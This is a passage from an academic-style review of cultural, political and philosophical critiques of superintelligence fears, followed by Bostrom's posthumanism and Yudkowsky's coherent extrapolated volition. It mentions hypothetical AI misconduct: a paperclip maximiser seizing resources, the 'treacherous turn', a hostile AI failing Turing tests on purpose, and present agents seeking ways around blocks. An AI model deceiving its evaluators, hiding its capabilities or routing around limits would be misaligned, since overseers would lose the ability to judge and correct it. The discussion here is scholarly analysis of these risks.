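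Cave takes no side on the modern science of general intelligence, but he claims that many people still connect being cleverer with having a right to rule, and that this makes them fear clever machines. If the more intelligent are natural masters, a machine more intelligent than us would be our master. He uses this to explain the researcher Kate Crawford's 2016 observation that the "loudest voices" on the dangers of superintelligence belonged to "affluent white men". He argues that such men have the most to lose because they have long justified their position by their supposed intelligence. A smarter machine would force them to give up either their position or the idea that justified it. Cave suggests that other people might worry less, since people who claim to be superior already oppress them.

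This may explain who worries about superintelligence, but it doesn't weaken Bostrom's argument, which doesn't assume that intelligence gives anyone a right to rule. A paperclip maximiser takes over only because it can, not because it thinks it is entitled to the Earth.

Cave gets closer to one of Bostrom's premises when he criticises the 2014 claim by Hawking, Russell and two colleagues that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. People in the eighteenth century credited industriousness and frugality, and intelligence tests don't measure leadership or charisma. If power depends on many such qualities, a machine that was very good only at reasoning might have less power than Bostrom expects. Bostrom could reply that his definition of superintelligence includes social skills, but a machine that also had those would be harder to build.

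Colonial history can also be a reason to worry about superintelligence. The colonisers were wrong to think they had superior minds, but they did have superior weapons and ships, which they used against people whose interests they ignored. Someone whose ancestors were colonised doesn't need Aristotle's theory to see the danger in a powerful newcomer, so it is far from obvious that people outside the elite would worry less.

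### Machines imagined as white

In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal argue that people in the English-speaking West picture intelligent machines as white. They cite experiments in which researchers recoloured pictures of a humanoid robot and asked participants its race. Between 53 and 70 per cent chose the race that matched the colouring, although they could have answered that the question did not apply. When Cave and Dihal searched for images of "artificial intelligence robot" in April 2020, most of the top results had white casings, white people's features or both. White actors play the Terminator, the replicants of *Blade Runner* and the android in *Ex Machina*.

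Cave and Dihal think AI is portrayed as white because white Westerners associate intelligence, professional work and power with themselves. When these Westerners imagine beings that will surpass them, they imagine "superlatives of themselves". Cave and Dihal don't think white film-makers simply make everything white by default, because Western science fiction often models its aliens on other races, as with Ming the Merciless, the East Asian-looking tyrant in *Flash Gordon*.

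Cave and Dihal also draw on Syed Mustafa Ali, who connects apocalyptic talk about AI with "White Crisis", the recurring fear among white people that others will overwhelm them. Ali sees transhumanism as partly a response to that fear. Once everybody else claims to be fully human, the people who used to reserve that status for themselves can stay dominant by becoming more than human. On this reading, the world they predict will end is the one in which they are dominant.

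The evidence about images is good, but it comes from films, robots and stock photographs, whereas Bostrom's maximiser has no face and he warned readers not to picture it as a person. Ali's theory is much harder to check. It would explain why most prominent transhumanists are white men, but so would the more ordinary explanation that white men have had easier access to computer science and philosophy departments. Checking whether interest in AI catastrophe rises and falls with anxiety about immigration could help distinguish the two explanations.

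A maximiser would be no less dangerous if either theory were correct. Cave and Dihal's practical concern is that people who imagine AI as a white professional will worry about the lawyers it might replace and pay less attention to marginalised people, whom it is likely to affect more.

### Eugenics and transhumanism

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they regard as a single bundle of ideologies. In a 2024 paper, which Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) grew out of Anglo-American eugenics. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their account, the early eugenicists tried to stop "unfit" people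 from having children, and a second wave emerged in the 1990s, when new biotechnology made it possible in theory to improve human beings within a single generation. Members of the second wave deny sharing the prejudices of the first, but Gebru and Torres doubt them.

Transhumanism does have a historical link to eugenics. Julian Huxley, who probably gave transhumanism its name, was a prominent eugenicist. But as with other debunking arguments, a bad origin does not make a claim false. The eugenicist Francis Galton developed the statistical idea of correlation, and nobody rejects it for that reason.

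Gebru and Torres mostly attack the hope for AGI, but one of their arguments supports the fear of it. According to their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society carries, engineers can test a system with a specific application for safety but cannot properly test something as undefined as AGI.

Torres, one of the two people who coined TESCREAL, shares the fear of superintelligence but rejects the ideology that is supposed to explain it. *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres's hostile Truthdig article about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes their hopes for a posthuman future as "digital eugenics". But Torres agrees with them that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone, perhaps as builders destroy an ant colony to make room for a road. Torres doubts that such a machine is close, but wants a permanent ban on building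 one.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative, since it covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will lead to deaths. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) more usefully distinguishes a concept from a particular conception of it. For example, nearly everyone values justice, but people disagree about what it requires. Similarly, someone can want AI to be safe without sharing the transhumanists' view of AGI's place in history.

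*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness that builds on Gebru and Torres, argues that the threat of apocalypse drives members of the movement to develop AGI first rather than stopping them from developing it. That describes some company founders better than it describes Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to forbid the race. The paper also argues that the humanity these people promise to liberate does not include Black and other marginalised people. Even a reader convinced that AI could kill everyone has to take this seriously, because a plan that prevents extinction could still leave many people oppressed.

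### Superintelligence as a strategy for power

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan focuses more on how people use the idea, which he calls "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warns about AGI while racing to build it. Executives who present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians can ask for enormous investment and little regulation, and can say that if they slow down, someone less careful will build it first.

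O'Sullivan's best evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was about profit", and that companies set aside talk of saving humanity when it gets in the way. The episode is good evidence that a company's warnings may not restrain it, but it doesn't show whether the warnings were sincere or whether they were true.

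He says that people arguing about future machines overlook the harm AI does now. Amazon uses handheld devices to dictate its warehouse workers' movements. Moderators, mostly in the Global South, watch footage of child abuse and sexual violence so that AI systems can learn to filter it. Software directs the police to neighbourhoods that "mysteriously correlate with racial demographics". Governments could act on these political problems today, whatever happens with superintelligence.

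O'Sullivan also claims that fear of the future takes attention away from these harms, which is harder to establish. He points out that an American executive order on AI placed its strictest requirements on the largest models. But by his own account the same order mentioned civil rights and labour, and the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms. He would need evidence that governments would have done more for warehouse workers if nobody had warned about extinction.

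O'Sullivan and Chiang disagree about motive. O'Sullivan thinks the shift of attention is "neither accidental nor benign", while Chiang took the fear to be genuine and cited Zuckerberg's silence as evidence. A strategy for power plausibly explains what some executives say, but it doesn't explain Yudkowsky and Soares well. A large company might welcome rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, but it would gain nothing from the global ban on its main product that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

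O'Sullivan concedes much of this. He credits Bostrom with organising a sprawling set of fears into a rigorous framework, and says the problem is how easily such ideas are distorted in politics and business. He also says his proposals for democratic control do not depend on whether superintelligence arrives.

### Who fears AI

Several of these explanations start from who speaks publicly about the danger. Crawford's remark still fits fairly well, at least in sex and access, since Yudkowsky, Soares, Bengio and Russell are all men whom publishers and journalists listen to. But the people who speak most about a danger are not necessarily those who worry most about it.

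If a town has 1,000 affluent white men and 9,000 other people, and 30 per cent of each group fear superintelligence, then 300 affluent white men and 2,700 others are worried. If one in ten of the worried affluent white men gets to speak in public, but only one in 270 of the worried others does, the town will hear from 30 affluent white men and 10 other people. Affluent white men will then be three quarters of the speakers, though they are only a tenth of the people who worry.

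Cave's suggestion that people outside the elite worry less is therefore a guess. Testing it would require a survey, and he doesn't cite one. A useful survey would have to ask about extinction separately from jobs, policing and surveillance. A warehouse worker may be very afraid of AI without ever having thought about superintelligence, and a question about AI in general would wrongly count her as agreeing with Yudkowsky. The survey would also have to compare people who know the argument equally well, because people can't accept or reject an argument they have never heard.

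Chiang's theory is easier to test because it predicts that the fear should be strongest among people who run or work for ruthless companies. Facebook is one of his main examples, yet its founder, Zuckerberg, was complacent about AI, and LeCun, one of its senior AI researchers, publicly dismissed the fear two years later. Musk and Gates fit the theory, but with two people on each side, the cases Chiang chose don't support it.

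## The charge of narcissism

Some critics trace ideas about superintelligence to vanity rather than to capitalism or race. Bratton (2015), in *Outing Artificial Intelligence*, asks people to abandon the "conceit" that a true AI must care deeply about humanity. Both the robot boy in Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.*, who longs to be human, and Skynet in the *Terminator* films, which wants to exterminate us, are preoccupied with us. Bratton opens with a scene from Voltaire in which a philosopher tells two visitors from space that their suns and stars exist solely for the use of man, and the visitors collapse laughing.

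Bratton thinks the Turing test helped this conceit persist. In the test, a computer counts as intelligent if it can pass for a person in a written conversation, but nobody tests an aeroplane by whether it fools birds. Alan Turing himself compared some objections to thinking machines with the old objections to Copernicus, and Bratton likewise calls the expectation of humanlike AI essentially "pre-Copernican". He also thinks such attitudes do harm. Whales and dolphins have language, but because it isn't like ours, philosophers failed for centuries to recognise their thinking or the agony people caused them.

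He then suggests that people may fear a machine's indifference more than its hatred: "Worse than being seen as an enemy is not being seen at all."

### Where Bratton and Bostrom agree

Bratton cites Bostrom's paperclip maximiser with approval, calling it a case of "artificial idiocy", in which a system carries out its program all too well. His chapter is still easy to read as an attack on Bostrom. In *Alleys of Your Mind*, the 2015 collection that contains it, Pasquinelli introduces the chapter as a reply to alarm about AI, on the ground that the idea of a machine coming to wipe out mankind is a projection of animal traits such as predatory instincts.

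Bratton warns that an AI might threaten our existence because it is "both powerfully intelligent and disinterested in humans". He adds that a hostile AI would presumably fail our Turing tests on purpose, which is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn. So he and Bostrom agree about how a dangerous AI might behave. His charge of narcissism applies to film-makers and to anyone who assumes that a superintelligence would find us interesting.

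His suggestion that people really fear a blow to their pride is less convincing. If they did, a machine that ignored us and left for another galaxy should be as frightening as one that ignored us and blocked our sunlight. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry about losing the sunlight, and people have good reason not to want to die, whether or not the machine that kills them notices them.

Bratton also criticises transhumanism, which he calls "transcendentally anthropocentric", though he hardly explains the phrase. He presumably means that transhumanists replace present-day humans with improved humans as the summit of creation. He also objects to people who want machines to be wholly subservient to human wishes, and invites them to search the internet for "pig decapitating machine". This objection concerns what people want from machines, so it could be right even if Bostrom has described the danger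 correctly.

Another critic, the sociologist Steve Fuller, complains that Bostrom thinks too little of humanity. In a 2015 essay published by IEET, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, Fuller grants that Bostrom's machine does not revolt and would destroy us "almost as an afterthought". But he says Bostrom "shortchanges humanity" by underestimating how well people adapt to upheaval and by leaving out the possibility that they will merge with machines. It would be odd for vanity about humanity to produce a theory that Fuller considers unfair to humanity.

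### Carrico on alien intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Alien Intelligence*, Dale Carrico, who teaches rhetoric at Berkeley, argues that Bratton's alien machine is itself a fantasy. He was answering a version of Bratton's essay that ran in The New York Times. Carrico agrees that machines have no malice, but asks why Bratton gives up "diabolical malevolence" and keeps "diabolical indifference". If a bulldozer's driver passes out and it swerves into a crowded street, the bulldozer is dangerous, but imagining that it has a mind doesn't help anyone understand the danger.

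Carrico's main objection is that talk of alien intelligence excuses the people who build and use the machines. He blames the financial crisis of 2008 on bankers and the officials who protected them, not on their trading software, and he points out that people code, sell and deploy every "autonomous" weapon. He also doubts Bratton's modesty. He suggests that people merely swapped "one megalomania for another" after Copernicus, when they stopped believing they were God's favorites and began to hope for godlike powers of their own.

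Carrico is right that calling a system intelligent can hide the people behind it, but it doesn't have to. A dog has a mind, and its owner is still responsible when it bites someone. Carrico's objection to calling a machine indifferent is weaker, because indifference is only a lack of concern. We can call a bulldozer indifferent without imagining that it has a mind. Bostrom's machine differs from a bulldozer because it can plan. A driverless bulldozer stops at a strong enough wall, whereas the AI agents of late 2026 often look for another way when something blocks them. Any prediction of what they will do has to take that into account.

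### The pattern of apocalypse

In 2024, Bratton moved the charge of vanity from humanity to the people who warn about AI. *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* describes the talk of AI "doomers" as self-congratulatory and obsessed with the end of the world. If AI could end humanity, he says, the people in charge of it "must be Very Important People". This plausibly explains why some people inside AI companies like the idea, but it is a less plausible explanation for Yudkowsky and Soares, who want superintelligence banned. Bratton also mocks the doomers for expecting a "malevolent and human-obsessed" superintelligence, although in 2015 he had used Bostrom's example to show that a dangerous machine need not be either.

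Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had already made a more careful comparison with religious prophecy. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) lists three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: believers feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) finds the same elements in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both men complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die. They expect vastly intelligent machines very soon, and they expect people to copy their minds into computers and live forever. Computers would even resurrect the dead by simulating them in enough detail.

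| Feature | Ancient apocalypse | Moravec and Kurzweil | Bostrom and Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies limit minds, then die | Ageing and death |
| The new world | God's kingdom | A virtual world of machines and copied minds | Perhaps wonderful, perhaps only paperclips |
| New bodies | Glorified, like those of angels | Software | A transhumanist hope, but not a premise of the argument |
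| Certainty | God has ordained it | Evolution makes it inevitable | People could prevent it |
| Timing | Soon | Soon | Quite possibly soon |

The biggest difference is in certainty about a good outcome. Ancient believers were sure that God would win, and Moravec and Kurzweil think progress will bring about a morally good future. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think a bad outcome is likely unless people do something difficult. As a teenager, Yudkowsky was in a hurry to reach the Singularity and fit Geraci's pattern much better. Bostrom is connected to it too, since he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which Geraci names among the groups that spread these ideas.

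The closest parallel to religion in Yudkowsky's circle is probably Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that caused alarm in 2010 on LessWrong, the forum he founded. It imagines a future superintelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* examines how the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments and treats the expectation of such a being as implicit religion. A machine that keeps track of who helped it is also a good example of the conceit Bratton described. But the basilisk is not part of the argument that a machine with an indifferent goal would be dangerous.

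Geraci also claims that beliefs like Moravec's and Kurzweil's result from the Jewish and Christian background of Western culture. He tests this somewhat as Xenophanes tested beliefs about the gods, by looking at people with a different religion. In Japan, where Shinto finds sacred power in trees, rocks and manufactured objects, priests performed rituals when factories installed their early robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have "the Buddha-nature within them". This is decent evidence that religion affects how people welcome robots, but it is little evidence about forecasts of superintelligence, because people can welcome a factory robot without predicting what future machines will do. Geraci would need to find people from another religious background who had considered the same argument about self-improving machines and expected something different. He acknowledges that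 the comparison needs considerably more data.

### Whether the likeness is evidence

Yudkowsky told Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he is not religious and that humanity should just say "Oops" about religion. This doesn't answer Geraci, who says that nearly all the authors he studied reject God but keep the themes of salvation. However, Geraci is interested in how such beliefs influence the public, and he says they matter whether or not they are plausible. A critic who wants to use the resemblance to religion against Bostrom has to add that beliefs of this kind are usually false.

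A LessWrong user called taw put the Singularity in the same class as every other belief in the coming of a new world, and said that none of them had come true. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) replied that past cases are a good guide only when they closely resemble one another and the new case. He gave the example of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, and said that this was what they usually did. Their past essays were therefore a good guide to when they would finish the next one.

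Self-improving AI has no such record. Hanson compares it with farming and industry, while Yudkowsky prefers a comparison with the origin of life, and the two lead to different forecasts. Yudkowsky called trading such comparisons "reference class tennis". He preferred to reason about causes, even if that gave only vague predictions.

Hanson answered in the comments that long chains of reasoning about a system's inner workings tend to rest on poorly tested concepts. He wanted Yudkowsky to examine how well others had done when relying on abstractions such as "intelligence". This is a better objection than taw's, which was about the argument's resemblance to the Book of Daniel, because it addresses the quality of the argument.

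The long record of failed prophecies shows that people are quick to believe the end is near, which is a reason to distrust a mere feeling that it is. But the record is biased for predictions of human extinction. Nobody would be left to write down a correct one, so every such prediction that anyone can check has failed.

### Living at the most important time in history

Bostrom writes in the preface to *Superintelligence* that controlling such a machine is "probably the last challenge we will ever face". If he is right, people alive now or soon will decide what happens to everyone who might ever live. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks anyone who reaches a conclusion like this should suspect a mistake. MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, supposes that a trillion trillion people are still to come. Before looking at any evidence, a person should treat themselves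 as a random member of that population, so their chance of being among the million most influential is

10⁶ / 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸,

or about the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. By "influential" MacAskill means able to do a lot of good by using resources now instead of investing them for later.

Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, yet nobody is suspicious when one turns up. But if the cards come out in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the belief that one lives at the hinge of history is like the perfect order, because bad reasoning would explain it so easily. People notice the events around them more than those of the distant past or future. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the rival states, telling him that this was "the one moment in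 10,000 ages".

Even if only a hundred trillion people are yet to be born, the starting probability is one in 100 million. Raising it to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill notes that this ratio is about three for a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, and he doubts that informal arguments about AI can provide vastly stronger evidence.

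Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill has assumed a huge future, when people who believe in the hinge think humanity may not have one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. That possibility alone makes the starting probability at least

1/10 × 1 million / 7.7 billion, or about 1 in 77,000.

This is still low, but it is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure. A sceptic can reply that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is itself disputed. But MacAskill's calculation can't rule that chance out, because it starts from the assumption that humanity survives.

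Defenders of the hinge can say that somebody has to live at any turning point, but any given person is unlikely to, so the claim that we do still needs evidence. Karnofsky offers some in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*. The galaxy looks empty, and our civilisation may develop the technology to spread through it. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he says that even if this took 100,000 years, we would be among the earliest intelligent life in the galaxy. So we already have evidence that we are not a random draw from everyone who will ever live. MacAskill accepts that we are unusually early, but replies that people in the next few centuries will be early too. The evidence therefore supports an important millennium better than an important decade.

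The belief that one's own small circle will decide the outcome is harder to defend. Yudkowsky came close to holding it in 1999, when he proposed an organisation to bring about the Singularity. The ban he now wants would depend on governments, so he has since moved away from that belief.

MacAskill's argument should make Bostrom less confident that people alive today will settle the fate of the galaxy. It does much less to show that superintelligence would be safe. A machine that killed eight billion people would be a catastrophe in any century, even if nobody ever lived on another planet.

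## The posthuman future and human values as its standard

Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear superintelligence partly because it could cost humanity a wonderful future. Their picture of that future needs as much scrutiny as their fears, because people can't design a machine to pursue a good outcome without deciding whose idea of good to use.

### Bostrom's posthumans

*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity far beyond what any human could now reach without new technology. Bostrom lists three such capacities: healthspan, the ability to stay healthy, active and productive; cognition, which includes memory, reasoning and the appreciation of things like music and humour; and emotion, the ability to enjoy life and respond suitably to other people. Because one capacity is enough, somebody with an ordinary mind who stayed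 healthy for 500 years would be posthuman. Bostrom claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way.

Bostrom argues that people already want this. In a survey he cites, 27 per cent hoped to live to 100 or more, but 64 per cent thought reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no alcohol. He suspects that people who name a lower age are imagining a frail old age. He calls his position "a conservative extension of traditional ethics and values".

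Bostrom describes someone becoming posthuman to make the change easier to imagine. Early on, this person gives up watching four hours of television a day to play in a jazz band and write a first novel, and gets more out of Proust than out of gossip magazines. The person also makes new friends who discuss more serious subjects, in place of the old ones who talked about football in the pub. At 170, the same person plays games that no present-day human could follow and helps to reduce the suffering of wild animals.

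In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) expresses the same hopes through a letter from a possible future self, who urges the reader to secure life, expand cognition and elevate well-being. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a problem that success would create. He describes a world in which machines do everything useful, so nobody's effort serves any practical purpose, and people can redesign human nature. The Independent reports that he offers "five rings of defence" against futility. One is artificial purpose, such as climbing Mount Everest, which nobody needs to do but people find meaningful.

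In a 2024 review of *Deep Utopia*, Bayesian Investor complains that Bostrom mostly tries to satisfy the current culture of the people who debate utopia. Bostrom mentions only briefly that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, which the reviewer thinks is a stronger answer than Bostrom's main ones. The complaint also applies to the person who moves from football to Proust, since many people would call that a change of social class rather than an improvement.

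Yudkowsky was more reluctant to describe a good future. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he thought such speculation so enjoyable that it distracted people from the technical work, and he charged members of his mailing list $10 for 48 hours of it. He did sketch a "Nice Place to Live", where a superintelligence would set a few background rules simple enough for everyone to learn and leave the details of life to people. In blog posts on "fun theory" from 2008 and 2009, he added that people need novelty and real challenges. He criticised Iain M. Banks's Culture novels because their superintelligent Minds overshadow the human characters.

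### An enlarged human or an abandoned one

Critical posthumanism rejects the human as the measure of all things and usually opposes transhumanism. Bostrom remarks that the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, one of its best-known writers, uses "posthuman" in a completely different sense. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), Hayles criticises the humanist idea of a person as a self-contained individual who owns himself and controls his body through reason and will. She argues that people who hope to copy minds into computers have kept this idea of the person but left out the body. Cary Wolfe, in *What Is Posthumanism?* (2010), similarly regards transhumanism as an intensified form of humanism. Transhumanists want to increase human reason, while Wolfe wants people to stop thinking that it raises them above other animals.

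Bostrom's writings mostly support this. His posthumans have more memory, more understanding and more control over their own lives, and *Letter from Utopia* advises readers to move their minds to "more durable media". But he never claimed to leave humanism behind. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2005) says that transhumanism has roots in secular humanism. Hayles and Wolfe therefore need to show that the humanist ideal is mistaken, not just that he holds it. Hayles's best argument is that human thought depends on having a body, so a copied mind might lose more than its owner expected.

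Other critics object that transhumanists abandon what makes a human life good. Bostrom (2005), in *In defense of posthuman dignity*, calls them bioconservatives and names Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama among them. Fukuyama called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea, and Sorgner's *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?* turns that claim into a question. One version of the objection is that what is good for a living thing depends on its kind, so it would not be good for a clover to grow into a rhododendron, even if rhododendrons thrive.

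Bostrom replies that a clover has interests only in a metaphorical sense, while a person can take an interest in becoming something else. He compares becoming posthuman to growing up. A child gains enormous abilities and loses a few, such as the ability to learn a language without an accent, and nobody calls this a misfortune. The comparison helps, but a child grows into a kind of life that millions of adults already know, and no one has yet been posthuman. Bostrom also allows exceptions. A man whose deepest commitment is to a wife who doesn't want him to become posthuman might be worse off if he did.

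Both objections can be right, because they concern different parts of human life. Transhumanists keep the humanist ideal of a person who reasons and chooses, but want to give up the ageing body and the short life that people have always had. Hayles, who thinks people should accept that they are finite, is closer to Kass on this point than to Bostrom. But the two schools can't both be right about why this matters, because bioconservatives want to protect human nature and Wolfe denies that there is a fixed human nature that sets us apart.

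*Transhumanist Values* contains some support for each side. According to its abstract, transhumanists want new values "beyond human values", but in the text Bostrom writes that "the posthuman values can be our current values". He relies on the philosopher David Lewis, who held that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On this theory, music that no human can hear might already be among our values. The abstract refers to Bostrom in the third person, so someone else may have written it, and the text is a better guide to his view. Judging by the text, the posthumanists' charge of continuity is the more accurate of the two.

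### How coherent extrapolated volition would work

Yudkowsky's proposal for what a superintelligence should do, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), also relies on what people would want under better conditions. His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, explains the motive with the example of the ancient Greeks building a superintelligence. If they had programmed in their own values, they would have filled the future with glorious deaths in battle. We may be as wrong as they were, so it would be bad to make a list of our present values permanent.

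The procedure has five steps.

1. The machine models the mind of every human now alive, including young children and people who have never heard of AI.
2. It works out what each person wants, which may differ from what they ask for. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred wants box B.
3. It estimates what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished to be, and had grown up further in the company of others.
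4. It looks for wishes on which these improved versions of people agree.
5. It acts on those wishes. They may include a wish to replace the whole procedure with something better.

The third step involves more than correcting facts. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to murder Steve and says he wants to protect other people. His real motive is hatred, but he believes hatred is never an acceptable reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense. The idealisation is therefore based on Fred's own standards rather than the programmers'.

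The further the machine carries this process, the less people may recognise the result. Yudkowsky calls this "distance". Fred would agree with his improved wishes at a short distance as soon as someone explained them, but at a long distance he would find them incomprehensible. Yudkowsky therefore wants distant wishes to work mainly as warnings. For example, if our remote future selves probably valued cheesecake enormously, for reasons we couldn't grasp, the machine shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

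*Time to think about ASI constitutions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the worry that extrapolated values could be "quite alien or undesirable" by present standards. Yudkowsky thinks some of this is unavoidable. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by interracial marriage in 2000, and he doesn't think their horror should have given them a veto. But horror could also be a sign that the machine had made a mistake, and the two kinds of horror may feel the same. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

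### Where people's wishes conflict

Yudkowsky suggests that under CEV, a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Hatreds would tend to cancel out, since each side in a feud wants the opposite of what the other wants, while wishes for everyone's good would add up. Where people still disagree, the machine should usually leave the matter to them. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would agree on not being turned into paperclips, but they might never agree on pizza toppings, so a friendly machine would prevent the first and let people choose their own toppings. If it found no agreement on anything, it should shut down.

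A rule for combining wishes can still go badly wrong. Bostrom has proposed a "parliamentary model", in which delegates for different views bargain with one another. In one version, if they reach no deal, a lottery makes one delegate dictator. Thomas Cederborg, whom Arbital credits with the objection, noticed what this would do if 1 per cent of people truly wanted to create hell for everyone else. Suppose that an ordinary winner would produce a future worth 1 to the others, and that hell would be worth −100. The lottery is then worth

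0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

The other 99 per cent would do better to give the cruel minority everything in exchange for a promise not to create hell, because that deal is worth 0 to them. Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that this was more than enough reason to reject the lottery. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

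The majority might also be cruel. Yudkowsky imagines a case in which 90 per cent of people, even after idealisation, would be happy to create artificial people and hurt them. His later account adds a check. After extrapolating everybody's wishes, the machine would test whether the result was acceptable under the extrapolated wishes of those who contributed to the project. If it wasn't, the machine would try again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. If the new result also failed the test, the machine would shut down.

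This protects the artificial people only if the contributors care about them. It also gives the builders a veto, which partly defeats Yudkowsky's aim of giving them no more say than anyone else. He limits them to a yes or no because detailed corrections would amount to taking over the world. That is a sensible compromise, but it shows the procedure can't be neutral about who is in charge at the start.

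### Why he thinks value is complex and fragile

Yudkowsky rejects the simpler plan of giving a machine ten good moral principles and calls it anthropomorphic. A human student who hears ten commandments fills in the gaps with feelings shared with the teacher, but a machine might have none of those feelings. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, he writes, so programmers who successfully copied ten of them would still leave out everything that depended on the rest.

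A powerful machine may sacrifice the values missing from its goal. Suppose its only goal is to keep people alive and free of pain. It would lock them indoors to prevent one extra accident in a million, because its goal counts even a tiny gain in safety but gives no weight to liberty. Yudkowsky's example is *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story in which robots protect people so thoroughly that people have no freedom left.

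In *Value Is Fragile*, a 2009 blog post, Yudkowsky builds on the argument that human value is complex by claiming that losing a single part can ruin the whole. He imagines a machine that has nearly all human values but lacks our dislike of boredom. It might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. Such a future would contain plenty of pleasure, but most people would think something had gone terribly wrong.

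The example makes it plausible that some omissions would be disastrous, but it doesn't show that most would be. A society whose members had no sense of humour would be poorer, but it might still contain love, knowledge and friendship. The danger also depends on how much of life the machine controls. If it only prevented murders, people could correct many of its omissions themselves. This seems to be part of the reason Yudkowsky proposes only a few background rules and wants CEV to give humanity no more than "emergency first aid".

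The argument also doesn't show that only humans could have good lives. A species that never got bored might enjoy repetition and not be harmed by what we would call monotony. Yudkowsky could answer that we would have to judge its life by our own values. This is true, but those values may include respect for ways of living that we wouldn't choose.

### Animals and digital minds

CEV takes its starting wishes only from living humans. In Yudkowsky's proposal, whether chimpanzees should become citizens, for example, depends on those humans' extrapolated wishes. Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. The first is that if we ought to include them, our improved selves will realise this and do so. The second is that animals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and could favour a world in which they ruled over other suffering animals. The third is that animals take no part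 in human politics, so they can't withdraw support from the project or fight over it.

Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, replies by imagining a version that extrapolates only men's values. Its defenders could say that men, once they knew more and thought longer, would surely take women's interests into account. Nobody would accept this, because women would have no protection if the prediction were wrong. Moret thinks the risk is greater for animals, since people already make huge numbers of them suffer on factory farms for the sake of taste.

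Arbital answers this kind of worry by counting how strongly people hold their preferences. Suppose 5 per cent of people care about animals with a strength of 40, while the other 95 per cent have a contrary preference with a strength of 1. Multiplying share by strength gives totals of 2 and 0.95, so the animals' defenders win. But if the majority's preference had a strength of 3, its total would be 2.85 and the animals would lose. In both cases, the totals leave out the animals' own wish not to suffer.

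The political reason for excluding animals, that they can't withdraw support, would also exclude babies and isolated tribes. Arbital includes those groups because it would be unkind to ignore them, because they will live in the resulting future, and because their relatives might object. These reasons give animals a good claim to inclusion too, since they will also live in that future and many people would object on their behalf. The remaining reason to exclude animals is practical, in that people might agree on a simple boundary. A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that they would, since a rich person might prefer to weight people by their current influence, and a traditionalist might include the dead.

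Moret proposes extrapolating the wishes of all sentient beings, including digital minds as soon as they exist. If the machine also counted everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create trillions of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes and then concentrate on satisfying them. Moret prevents this by letting the beings who already exist decide whether to create others. This works as long as nobody copies a large number of minds before the procedure starts. If 80 billion digital minds already existed alongside 8 billion humans, humans would have only one eleventh of the votes.

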